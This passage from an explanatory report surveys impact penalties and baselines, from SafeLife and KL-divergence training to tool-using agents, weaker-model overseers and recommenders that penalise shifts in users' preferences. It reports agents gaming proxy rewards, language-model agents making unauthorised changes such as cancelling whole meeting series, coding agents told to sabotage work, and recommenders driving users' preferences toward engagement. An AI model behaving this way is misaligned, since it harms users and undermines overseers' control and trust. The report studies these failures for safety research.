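A yellow score of about 0.1 is noise, since two random boards never match exactly. With λ = 0.5 the score rises to 0.91. Every new yellow cell differs from the starting board, so the agent can recover λ by destroying the cell, or prevent further losses by destroying the spawner. The same interference occurred on a smaller scale in the Sushi room. At λ = 1.5 the yellow patterns survive only because the agent does almost nothing. In creation levels the effect is much weaker, and the yellow score rises above the noise only at λ = 1.5.

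The penalty also distorted episode lengths. With λ = 0.5 the agent did nearly as much of its task as before, but took more than seven times as long. The penalty discouraged it from leaving a level because, in training, leaving took it straight into a new one, where fresh yellow cells would soon reduce its score whatever it did. In a separate set of navigation levels, where the only goal was to reach the exit, an unpenalised agent succeeded 64% of the time. With λ = 0.1 the success rate fell to 6.7%, and the agent did no less damage to green patterns.

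### Learning the auxiliary values

Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife in 2020. They replaced the table of values with neural networks and the random reward for every state with a single reward that a network could learn. Training had the following steps:

1. An agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and the program stores what the screen shows.
2. The program trains an autoencoder on these images. One network, the encoder, compresses each image to a single number, and another tries to reconstruct the image from that number.
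3. The encoder's number becomes the auxiliary reward. Nobody chooses what it represents, and it has no intended connection with green cells or with the task.
4. For the next million steps, another network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the most auxiliary reward an agent could collect after taking action a in state s.
5. The program freezes that network and trains a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|. Over this period λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

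The penalty needs no simulator, because both values are estimated from the current state. It uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so yellow cells that appear on their own do not increase it. λ rises gradually to give the agent time to learn the task first. If λ becomes too high, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

For comparison, they trained four other agents. Two had no penalty, one using the same learning method and the other using an older method, deep Q-learning. The third had a starting-state penalty like the one from 2019. The fourth had an attainable utility penalty whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, computed without an autoencoder. For each type of task, they generated four sets of eight levels and averaged the results over several runs on each set. The table compares the autoencoder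 version with the no-penalty agent that used the same learning method.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy creation | higher | 28% as many |
| Creation with more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% as many |
| Easy removal | about the same | about 75% as many |

The starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility in the easy removal levels and in the creation levels with extra green cells. This is as expected, since any damage to a green pattern on a static board is also a change from the start. But the agent with the starting-state penalty earned less reward than the attainable utility agent in every task. On boards with spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing. Attainable utility was the only penalty that worked reasonably well both on static boards and on boards with spawners.

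With spawners, the random pixel sum cut side effects by 48% with no loss of reward compared with the autoencoder version, but it achieved little elsewhere. So an arbitrary auxiliary reward can be enough, but not reliably.

### What remained unexplained in SafeLife

The method was sensitive to its settings. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. The results also depended on the choice of levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy creation task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%.

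In SafeLife, using more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. One worked well and four or eight worked poorly, whereas in the 2019 gridworlds about five random goals had worked better than one. Encoding the screen as more than one number also usually increased side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. The penalty is mostly noise when the network's estimates are poor.

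It is also unclear why a single meaningless reward works. Turner and colleagues offer the same explanation as for the gridworlds, that the abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. But the penalised agent learned its task faster than the unpenalised one, which shouldn't happen if the penalty only restricted the agent. They suggest that the penalty may have worked partly as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to guide learning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this shaping effect.

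The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. The penalty also reduced side effects when every episode used a new level, which gives better evidence of general learning. With a 16-number encoding, it seemed able to do so without a loss of reward. However, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. The penalty also does not address damage during training, which is a serious gap for a robot that learns in a real building.

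### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models already use a related penalty on a large scale. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers often train it further with rewards, for example from a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which has the same form as an impact penalty:

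expected reward − λ × D(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally a copy of the model from before this stage. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same options, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies with probability 0.5. If the trained model does the same, the divergence is 0. If it gives the first reply 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If it always gives the first reply, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it sometimes gives a reply that the reference model would never give, the divergence is infinite.

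With this penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to Q(x)e^(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is its reward. If the first reply has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, a model trained with λ = 1 gives the first reply 73% of the time, and one trained with λ = 0.1 almost always gives it. As with the quadratic penalty on the lake, every finite λ allows some movement away from the baseline.

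The usual purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the model's language intact. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as a way to preserve fluency and diversity. Without it, a model can drift into meaningless text that scores well. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured this by training on the scores of a small reward model and judging the results with a larger one. The reference model scored 16.4, the model trained without a penalty scored 9.2, and the model trained with a KL penalty scored 16.8.

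### Why similar actions can have different effects

The KL penalty measures deviation in the model's choices, whereas an impact penalty measures deviation in the world. Suppose a reference model picks one of two options 1% of the time, and training raises this to 5%. The divergence is about 0.04 whether the options are two ways of saying hello or two commands, one of which deletes a customer database.

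Small differences in action probabilities can also add up. Suppose rain adds 3 centimetres to the lake every day, and the dam's reference policy releases either 2 or 4 centimetres with equal probability, so the level stays constant on average. A trained policy releases 4 centimetres with a probability of 0.6. The divergence is only 0.02 a day, but the lake falls by an average of 73 centimetres in a year. Another policy releases 4 centimetres with a probability of 0.6 on odd days and 0.4 on even days. It has the same divergence every day, but the average level hardly changes. A penalty on this divergence would therefore be the same for both policies.

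Laidlaw and colleagues show the same problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The program chooses insulin doses, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy chose doses very similar to the reference policy's, only slightly lower on average, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

### Penalising the states an agent visits

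Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy that drains the lake spends much of its time at water levels the reference policy rarely reaches, so their occupancy measures differ greatly.

They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is

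χ² = Σₓ μ(x)²/μ₀(x) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies, and x is a state-action pair. If the trained policy visits some x 100 times as often as the reference policy, each visit adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence and 99 to chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that almost never occurs under the reference policy.

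Their argument for this choice is a theorem. It assumes that the specified reward, the proxy, has a correlation of r with what the designer really wants, measured over the situations the reference policy meets. It also assumes that the trained policy never enters a situation that the reference policy has no chance of meeting. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

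Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1. The true gain is then at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy moves further from the reference policy, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. Maximising the bound gives a penalty on √χ² with weight λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. This is one of the few formulas that derive λ from something measurable. But to know r, the designer must be able to judge the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a general guarantee of this kind.

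In a large environment, a policy's occupancy measure has too many entries to list, so researchers estimate the divergence with another neural network. The network learns to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and the more confidently it does so, the larger the penalty. Training alternates between this network and the policy. The method needs sample runs of the reference policy, but not a simulation of what would have happened at each moment without the agent.

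Apart from the language model, they tested four environments:

- Self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the cars can raise it by blocking the slip roads. The true reward reflects everyone's travel time.
- A government sets restrictions during a pandemic. The proxy omits the political cost.
- The insulin program treats its simulated patients.
- A robot in a gridworld waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

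The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
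| Proxy, χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both types of penalty prevented the disasters that came from optimizing the proxy alone. For insulin, the KL penalty on actions left the agent no better than the reference policy, while the occupancy penalties brought it close to an agent trained on the true reward. The occupancy penalties had only a small advantage in traffic, and in the pandemic even the best penalty recovered little of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best λ for each method by looking at the true reward, which a designer would not have, but they report that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of λ.

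Viewed as an impact penalty, this method uses a trusted reference policy as its baseline, so it has the drawbacks described earlier for such baselines. It also won't discourage damage that the reference policy routinely does, such as breaking vases.

The two approaches are equivalent for an ordinary chatbot, because its reply is a single action that ends the episode, with no later states to compare. They differ once a model acts over many steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues expected this difference to matter as language models began to use tools. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still includes a KL term towards a reference model in its objective, and excludes the text that tools return from the training loss because the model did not write it. This makes sense for learning to search and reason, but it means that training compares only the text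 the model writes, not the effects of its tool calls.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Such agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets to eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. This happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Across all runs, the rate ranged by model from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks.

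The benchmark identifies these changes by comparing everything the agent altered with a list of permitted changes written for each task, so it relies on the task-by-task specification that a general penalty is supposed to avoid. Ambiguous requests were the largest source of violations. If two emails fit the user's description, the agent should ask which one to forward, but in 38.8% of such cases it acted without asking. Instructing the agents to confirm before acting, without any numerical penalty, cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but also reduced task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

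No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains a tool-using language model with a general side-effect penalty, although one may exist. The closest training methods use narrower penalties. Some subtract reward for each tool call to save time and money. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty of this kind early in training may produce agents that avoid tools altogether, much as the SafeLife agents stopped moving when the final λ was too high. The number of calls is also a poor measure of impact, because an agent that reads ten files would lose more reward than one that deletes a single file.

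In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to avoid specific harmful tool calls. Every tool in their simulated office has a label describing its effect, such as calculating a date, deleting an event or sending an email. A program uses the labels to check whether an agent asked before doing something irreversible, whether it repeated an action such as sending an email, and whether it looked at an item before changing it. An untrained model with four billion parameters made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 tasks. Training on examples of correct behaviour eliminated the violations on tasks of the same type.

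They then tested whether discouraging bad calls would help further. They gave the model pairs of good and bad actions and added a term to the training loss, with a weight of λ = 0.3, that rose with the probability of the bad action. They compared several versions of this term with a control model that only continued training on good examples, and none did better than the control on unfamiliar tasks. The good habits also carried over only partly to an online shop with new tools, because the model had learned to decide when to ask from the tools' names rather than their effects. These results concern penalties on particular actions in small models, so they don't show how a penalty on changes to the world would perform. They suggest, however, that training on good examples can achieve much of what the designers of impact penalties intended.

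Overman and Bayati come closest to an impact penalty for language-model agents, though they apply it when the agent chooses an action, not during training. They replace the auxiliary goals of attainable utility with scores from weaker models, which act as overseers. Each overseer scores every available action, and the penalty for an action is the difference between its score and the baseline action's score, summed over the overseers. This avoids learning any long-term values.

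Their program also adjusts λ while the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles at a level where about one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers give every other action a score at least slightly different from the baseline's.

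They tested this in text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions for the player, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with one ethical question, such as honesty. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

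| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. The agent lost no reward at the loosest target but did lose some at the stricter ones. In a second experiment, with coding agents that sometimes had instructions to sabotage their work, the rates also followed the targets, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

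This removes the need to guess λ in advance, but the program has to learn from violations as they happen. In the games λ started at zero, so the agent began with no restraint. The method also needs a way to recognise each violation afterwards, and the games used another call to Sonnet 4.5 for this. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, λ must rise very high to block it, and before it gets that high it will block harmless actions that they notice more easily. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against extremely rare catastrophes.

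## Penalising changes to people's preferences

The penalties described so far cover changes to rooms, lakes and files. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products that a person sees, can change what that person likes. Designers can add an impact penalty that keeps the user's preferences near their baseline.

### Why a reward for engagement favours influence

A recommender usually earns reward when the user clicks, watches or buys. It can earn more by finding content that matches the user's preferences, or by changing those preferences to fit the content. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences bring in more reward than others. The platform may have more content for them, or strong preferences may lead to more engagement than mild ones.

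*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The first exposure earns −100, because he still judges it by his original preferences, and each later one earns 100. If leaving him alone earns 0, three exposures earn 100 in total, so a system that plans three steps ahead will change his preferences. The paper also proves that, in simple models with one possible, permanent change of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change if it allows a higher average reward per step.

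Planning only one step ahead does not reliably help. A short-sighted system chooses clickbait because it gets a click now, even though it loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Designers could instead rank preferences and reward the system for encouraging the better ones, but they would have to decide which of a person's preferences count. In another of the 2024 paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Even Bob's seemingly easier case is ambiguous, because the same numbers could describe someone who dislikes exercise until they have tried it, and many people would welcome that change. A baseline removes the need for a ranking, because designers only need some way for preferences to develop that they trust not to go badly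 wrong, and they penalise departures from it.

### Predicting how a recommender would change its users

To penalise a change in people's preferences, designers have to predict it. In the model in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a penalty on harmful content may have no effect on the best recommendations if designers treat preferences as fixed.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method represents a user's preferences and each item of content as lists of numbers, u and x. The engagement from an item is x·u, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The method also assumes a known choice model, in which the probability of picking an item grows with e^(βx·u), where β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. Without some such assumption, the researchers think it would be too difficult to infer preferences from choices. The method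 then works as follows:

1. The designers collect records of the lists that past recommenders showed and the items that users picked.
2. They train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that history. The choice model turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training compares this with the actual one.
3. To assess a new recommender, they let it propose a list, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat.
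4. They average many such simulated futures.

Past recommenders may already have changed existing users' preferences, so a forward prediction can miss some of the influence. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. A third predicts how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the start.

### Safe shifts and the distance between them

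Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, which they call "safe shifts": courses of preferences that they trust. The first is the user's initial preferences, a starting-state baseline. The second is natural preference shifts, the way the user's preferences would have changed without the system's interference. Ideally, this would describe a user who knew about all the available content and fully controlled their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers approximate these shifts using a recommender that shows content at random. This resembles an inaction baseline, with the random feed in place of the no-op.

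The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ′]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the actual recommender, uₜ is the user's actual preferences, and uₜ′ is the baseline preferences. The item is the same in both terms, so the formula measures how much less the user would have valued their actual choices if their preferences had followed the baseline. Suppose a user watches political videos that score 0.9 under her actual preferences but would have scored 0.2 if she had used the random feed. Each video adds 0.7 to D.

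Because D compares engagement, it expresses the change in preferences in the same units as the task reward, and it includes a change only if it affects how the user values what she picks. If her taste in music changed but she never picks music, D does not include that change. Other distances could be used instead. D can also be negative, when the user's choices suit her baseline preferences better than her current ones, and a negative value at one step can cancel a positive value at another.

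The penalised objective subtracts λ₁ times the distance from initial preferences and λ₂ times the distance from natural ones. (One algorithm in the paper adds the distance instead, which must be a slip.) Collecting the terms gives

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × actual engagement + λ₁ × engagement under initial preferences + λ₂ × engagement under natural preferences

In the experiments, all three engagements had equal weight, which corresponds to λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/3. Raising λ₁ and λ₂ is not always the cautious choice. If they add up to 1, the user's current preferences drop out of the objective, and above 1 the recommender earns reward for content that the user currently dislikes.

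### The experiment with simulated users

The researchers tested the method in 2022 on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Each preference and each item of content was a direction on a circle, with the items spread evenly around it. Users' preferences started near 130°. The simulation followed an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see, and they expected future lists to resemble the current one.

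Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. More consistent choices mean higher engagement, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences to 270°. The researchers designed the setup this way to bring out manipulation.

With random content, preferences drifted towards 80° but stayed somewhat spread out. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove preferences to the other side of the circle and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next step, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

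The table shows the total engagement from the items users picked, judged by each set of preferences and averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Preferences used to judge | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
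| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but from items that the same users would, on balance, have disliked under either their initial or their natural preferences. The penalty reduced the distance from natural preferences from 8.58 to 0.71 and the distance from initial preferences from 7.57 to −0.93. The negative value means that users picked items that suited their initial preferences better than their new ones.

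Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommender's higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Plots of the users' preferences, which are somewhat more independent evidence, show that preferences stayed closer to both baselines.

A real designer would have to train on the learned model of users instead. Recommenders trained this way gave similar results when evaluated on the true preferences, with a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Its estimates were still much higher for both penalised recommenders than for both unpenalised ones, so they could help flag a harmful recommender but not measure the harm.

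The learned model was trained on favourable data. The researchers collected 10,000 records and used 7,500 of them for training. Half of the 10,000 came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, as the random recommender always does. The training data therefore included many examples close to the natural baseline, whereas a commercial platform may have few records of random feeds. The simulated users also had to pick something from every list, and their preferences could change only through the content they expected to see. The researchers expect real people to be more complicated, for instance because their beliefs about the world also affect what they like. There appears to be no later test of the method on real users.

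### Whether the penalty holds back new interests

A twin diagram shows what the penalty compares. It contains two copies of the user's world:

- actual recommendations → actual preferences → penalty
- baseline recommendations → baseline preferences → penalty
- initial preferences and outside events → both sets of preferences

Only the user's actual preferences exist, so a model has to supply the baseline ones. The arrow from actual preferences to the penalty gives the recommender a control incentive on those preferences, as the penalty on the lake level did for the dam. The recommender therefore has a reason to stop the user from developing any interest that the baseline user lacks.

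Suppose cooking videos score 0.8 with a user who enjoys them, while astronomy videos score 0.1. A friend's influence would then interest her in astronomy, raising its score to 0.9 and lowering cooking's to 0.5. The recommender can prevent this change by never showing her astronomy videos. The table gives the highest total it can get per video if it adds up the engagement under each set of preferences, assuming that the natural baseline includes the new interest.

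| Objective | If the interest develops | If the recommender prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual engagement only | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Actual and initial | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Actual and natural | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| All three | 1.9 | 2.1 |

With the initial preferences as the baseline, the recommender gains by keeping her on cooking videos. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an objective based only on this distance would make the system try to keep preferences static. The natural baseline removes the incentive in this example, because the baseline user takes up astronomy too. But the combined objective from their experiments restores the incentive, because it still includes the initial preferences as a baseline.

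The natural baseline also helps only if the model predicts the new interest. A model trained on lists and choices has no information about the friend, so it predicts what similar users tend to do, and most of them do not take up astronomy. Her interest is missing from the natural baseline as well, so the recommender again gains by preventing it. The same problem arose when the inaction baseline was applied to the person who sometimes knocks over a vase.

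An interest that starts with a good recommendation is by definition absent from the natural baseline, so even a perfect model would count it as deviation. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that influence can be the main purpose of a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They conclude that using objectives based on natural preferences means giving up on helping people improve beyond how they would have changed anyway.

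Judging by people's natural preferences also does not guarantee that people stay close to them. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If left alone, he never tries, so he keeps the ambition. His AI assistant could push him into writing poetry, but he would then hate the life. A system that judges everything by his natural preferences keeps pushing him anyway, because he would still want to be a poet if it had left him alone. The 2022 objective is equivalent to this system's objective if the natural baseline is the only baseline and its weight is 1.

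A stricter alternative lets the system maximise engagement only if it does not change how preferences develop at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. Another alternative allows influence if the outcome is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would permit some beneficial changes, but in Bob's case it also allows only inaction.

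### When natural preferences are already shaped

Researchers disagree about what a neutral feed would be. The 2024 paper lists several comparisons from earlier work, including posts in chronological order, a different recommender, random content, and no platform at all. A user's preferences may develop differently under each, so the same recommender can produce a large deviation from one baseline and a small one from another. Even a random feed depends on what people have uploaded, and they may have made it so that the existing recommender would promote it.

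An experiment on the social network X shows how a platform's past influence can become part of the baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect, as Nature Asia reports. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

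If a designer estimated natural preferences by turning off the algorithm for existing users, their preferences would hardly change. The designer might conclude that the algorithm had little influence, although much of that influence had already happened. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that earlier studies had tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off, on people who had been exposed to it, potentially for years. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same flaw because it treats the results of earlier actions as given.

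Carroll and colleagues' backward estimate is meant to recover the preferences a user had on arrival. In their simulation, predicting what would have happened from then on was generally less accurate than their other estimates. The backward estimate also can't recover preferences from before the first record, and many people have already spent years on other platforms by then.

The choice of variable also matters. In the X experiment, people's opinions on current issues changed but their stated party allegiance did not, so a penalty on changes in allegiance alone would have been zero. *MEMOIR* (2026) found that the categories of products people reviewed on Amazon changed greatly between periods. However, someone who buys headphones and then a coat has not necessarily changed their tastes, and one cannot tell from the reviews which changes were natural and which the shop encouraged. By contrast,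 in *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people said after about 22 months that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still represented their preferences.

Data from outside a platform may give a better estimate of natural change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a dataset that follows the same people before and after life events, with 83,024 ratings and 960 reports of whether a planned event took place. This data could help a model predict that a new job will change what someone wants to read, but it would not show what those people would have wanted without recommenders.

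### Baselines in recent work on chatbots and recommenders

Recent work uses baselines to measure influence on users, model how they resist it, and propose limits on it. However, no known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains a recommender or chatbot with a penalty on deviation from natural preferences.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured how chatbots influenced real people who talked to an AI every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, and asked them at the start and end whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues.

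| Assigned topic | Preferred AI at the start | Preferred AI at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Personal conversations raised the preference for AI by 12.8 percentage points, if the non-personal group shows what would have happened without them. This baseline comes from observed people, so it needs no model of how preferences change. But it is only a group average, whereas Carroll and colleagues' penalty needs an estimate for each user. The non-personal group also talked to an AI every day, so the comparison isolates the effect of the topic rather than of using a chatbot.

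In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), the users themselves try to stay near a baseline, sometimes ignoring recommendations to protect their "innate" preferences. The model draws on the idea that people return to an earlier opinion once they consume less recommended content. The X results give reason to doubt that this always happens, since people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

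Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits instead of a penalty weight. At each step, they compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. They set one limit on this difference at each step and another on its sum over time. They describe the first as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline, however slowly they got there.

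Comparing expected preferences can also hide large effects. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to make a neutral user strongly support or strongly oppose a policy. The expected preference is still neutral, so the difference is zero. The paper is theoretical and leaves the choice of distance, limits and baseline open.

Kanwal and Tran want the baseline to depend on the setting. For a tutoring system, it could be what a student would come to value with a human tutor. They also accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction. Suppose a smoker would go on wanting cigarettes if left alone. A chatbot that helped him stop wanting them would incur a penalty for as long as the change lasted. A designer could avoid this by using a baseline in which the smoker quits, but would then have to decide which preferences are better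 for him.

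## Removing the incentive instead of penalising the change

A penalty on changes to users' preferences gives a recommender an incentive to hold those preferences near the baseline. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes this incentive by scoring each action as if the protected variable, such as users' preferences, had followed its baseline course, regardless of the action's actual effect on it. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the variable or holding it still.

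The method was developed for "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers find it hard to say which values of such a variable are good, sometimes because there is no agreed ranking, and an agent that deliberately influences the variable can easily do harm. Sometimes the influence may also be illegal. For example, a trading agent that deliberately moved a share price might be manipulating the market. As with a penalty, designers don't have to rank the values, only to predict how the variable would develop by default.

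### Scoring an action in an imagined world

To score an action, the program does the following:

1. It predicts how the protected variable would develop from now on under a default action, such as recommending something at random.
2. It predicts everything else under the action it is scoring, but with the protected variable on its default course.
3. It adds up the task reward in this imagined mixture, assuming that the agent follows its current policy at later steps.

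Let a be the action and ā the default action. Let Z(a) be the course that the protected variable takes under a, and let U(a, Z) be the task reward if the agent takes a and the variable follows the course Z. The objectives are then:

- no protection: U(a, Z(a))
- impact penalty: U(a, Z(a)) − λ × d(Z(a), Z(ā))
- path-specific objective: U(a, Z(ā))

The paper also subtracts the reward for the default action from the path-specific objective, but that reward is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

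Both methods need the baseline course Z(ā). The penalty compares the actual course with Z(ā), while the path-specific objective replaces the actual course with Z(ā) and so needs no deviation measure or λ. Since Z(ā) does not depend on a, no path runs from the decision through the protected variable to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

| What the agent might do | Impact penalty | Path-specific objective |
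|---|---|---|
| Move the variable to earn more | gains the extra reward, loses λ per unit | gains nothing |
| Move the variable as a by-product | loses λ per unit | loses nothing |
| Stop others from moving the variable | gains, if the baseline omits their change | gains nothing |

In the dam example, the lake level is a by-product that does not affect revenue, so scoring actions as if the lake were full changes none of the scores. The agent releases all 20 centimetres, just as it would with no protection. If the designers instead protect the turbine flow, with no release as the default, the imagined flow is always zero and every release earns nothing. The method is useful only for a variable that the agent could exploit but doesn't need for its task.

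### Pushing someone off a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which runs beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | earns 1, ends | earns 1, ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | earns 10, ends |
| Push the person | person falls into the river | nothing happens |

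An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, which would keep the short way closed, so it takes the long way and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues do not regard the lower reward as a failure, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. With a corrected score that subtracts 11 for the push, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent still gets 1.

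The path-specific agent responds to where the person actually is. In one version, it takes a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushes the person by mistake. It then takes the short way, because its next decision starts from the new situation. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 on the corrected score. The difference implies that the person ends up in the river in about one run in twenty. An agent that always took the long way would score worse after such an accident. But the path-specific agent has no reason to pull the person out.

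The paper's payoffs are enough to calculate what an agent with an impact penalty would do, though the paper does not test one here. Suppose the baseline is the person's starting position, and the agent loses λ if the person ends up anywhere else. Pushing the person gives 10 − λ and the long way gives 1, so the agent pushes if λ is below 9. If the ice cream were worth 100, it would push for any λ below 99. The path-specific agent takes the long way in both cases.

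Two variations on the story show further differences between the methods. In one, the person is about to walk away, and the agent could block them without losing any reward. In the other, the agent can also take a narrow route worth 2, but it would knock the person into the river as it passed.

| Situation | Penalty with λ = 12 | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Original | takes the long way | takes the long way |
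| Person is about to leave | blocks the person, takes the long way | doesn't gain by blocking |
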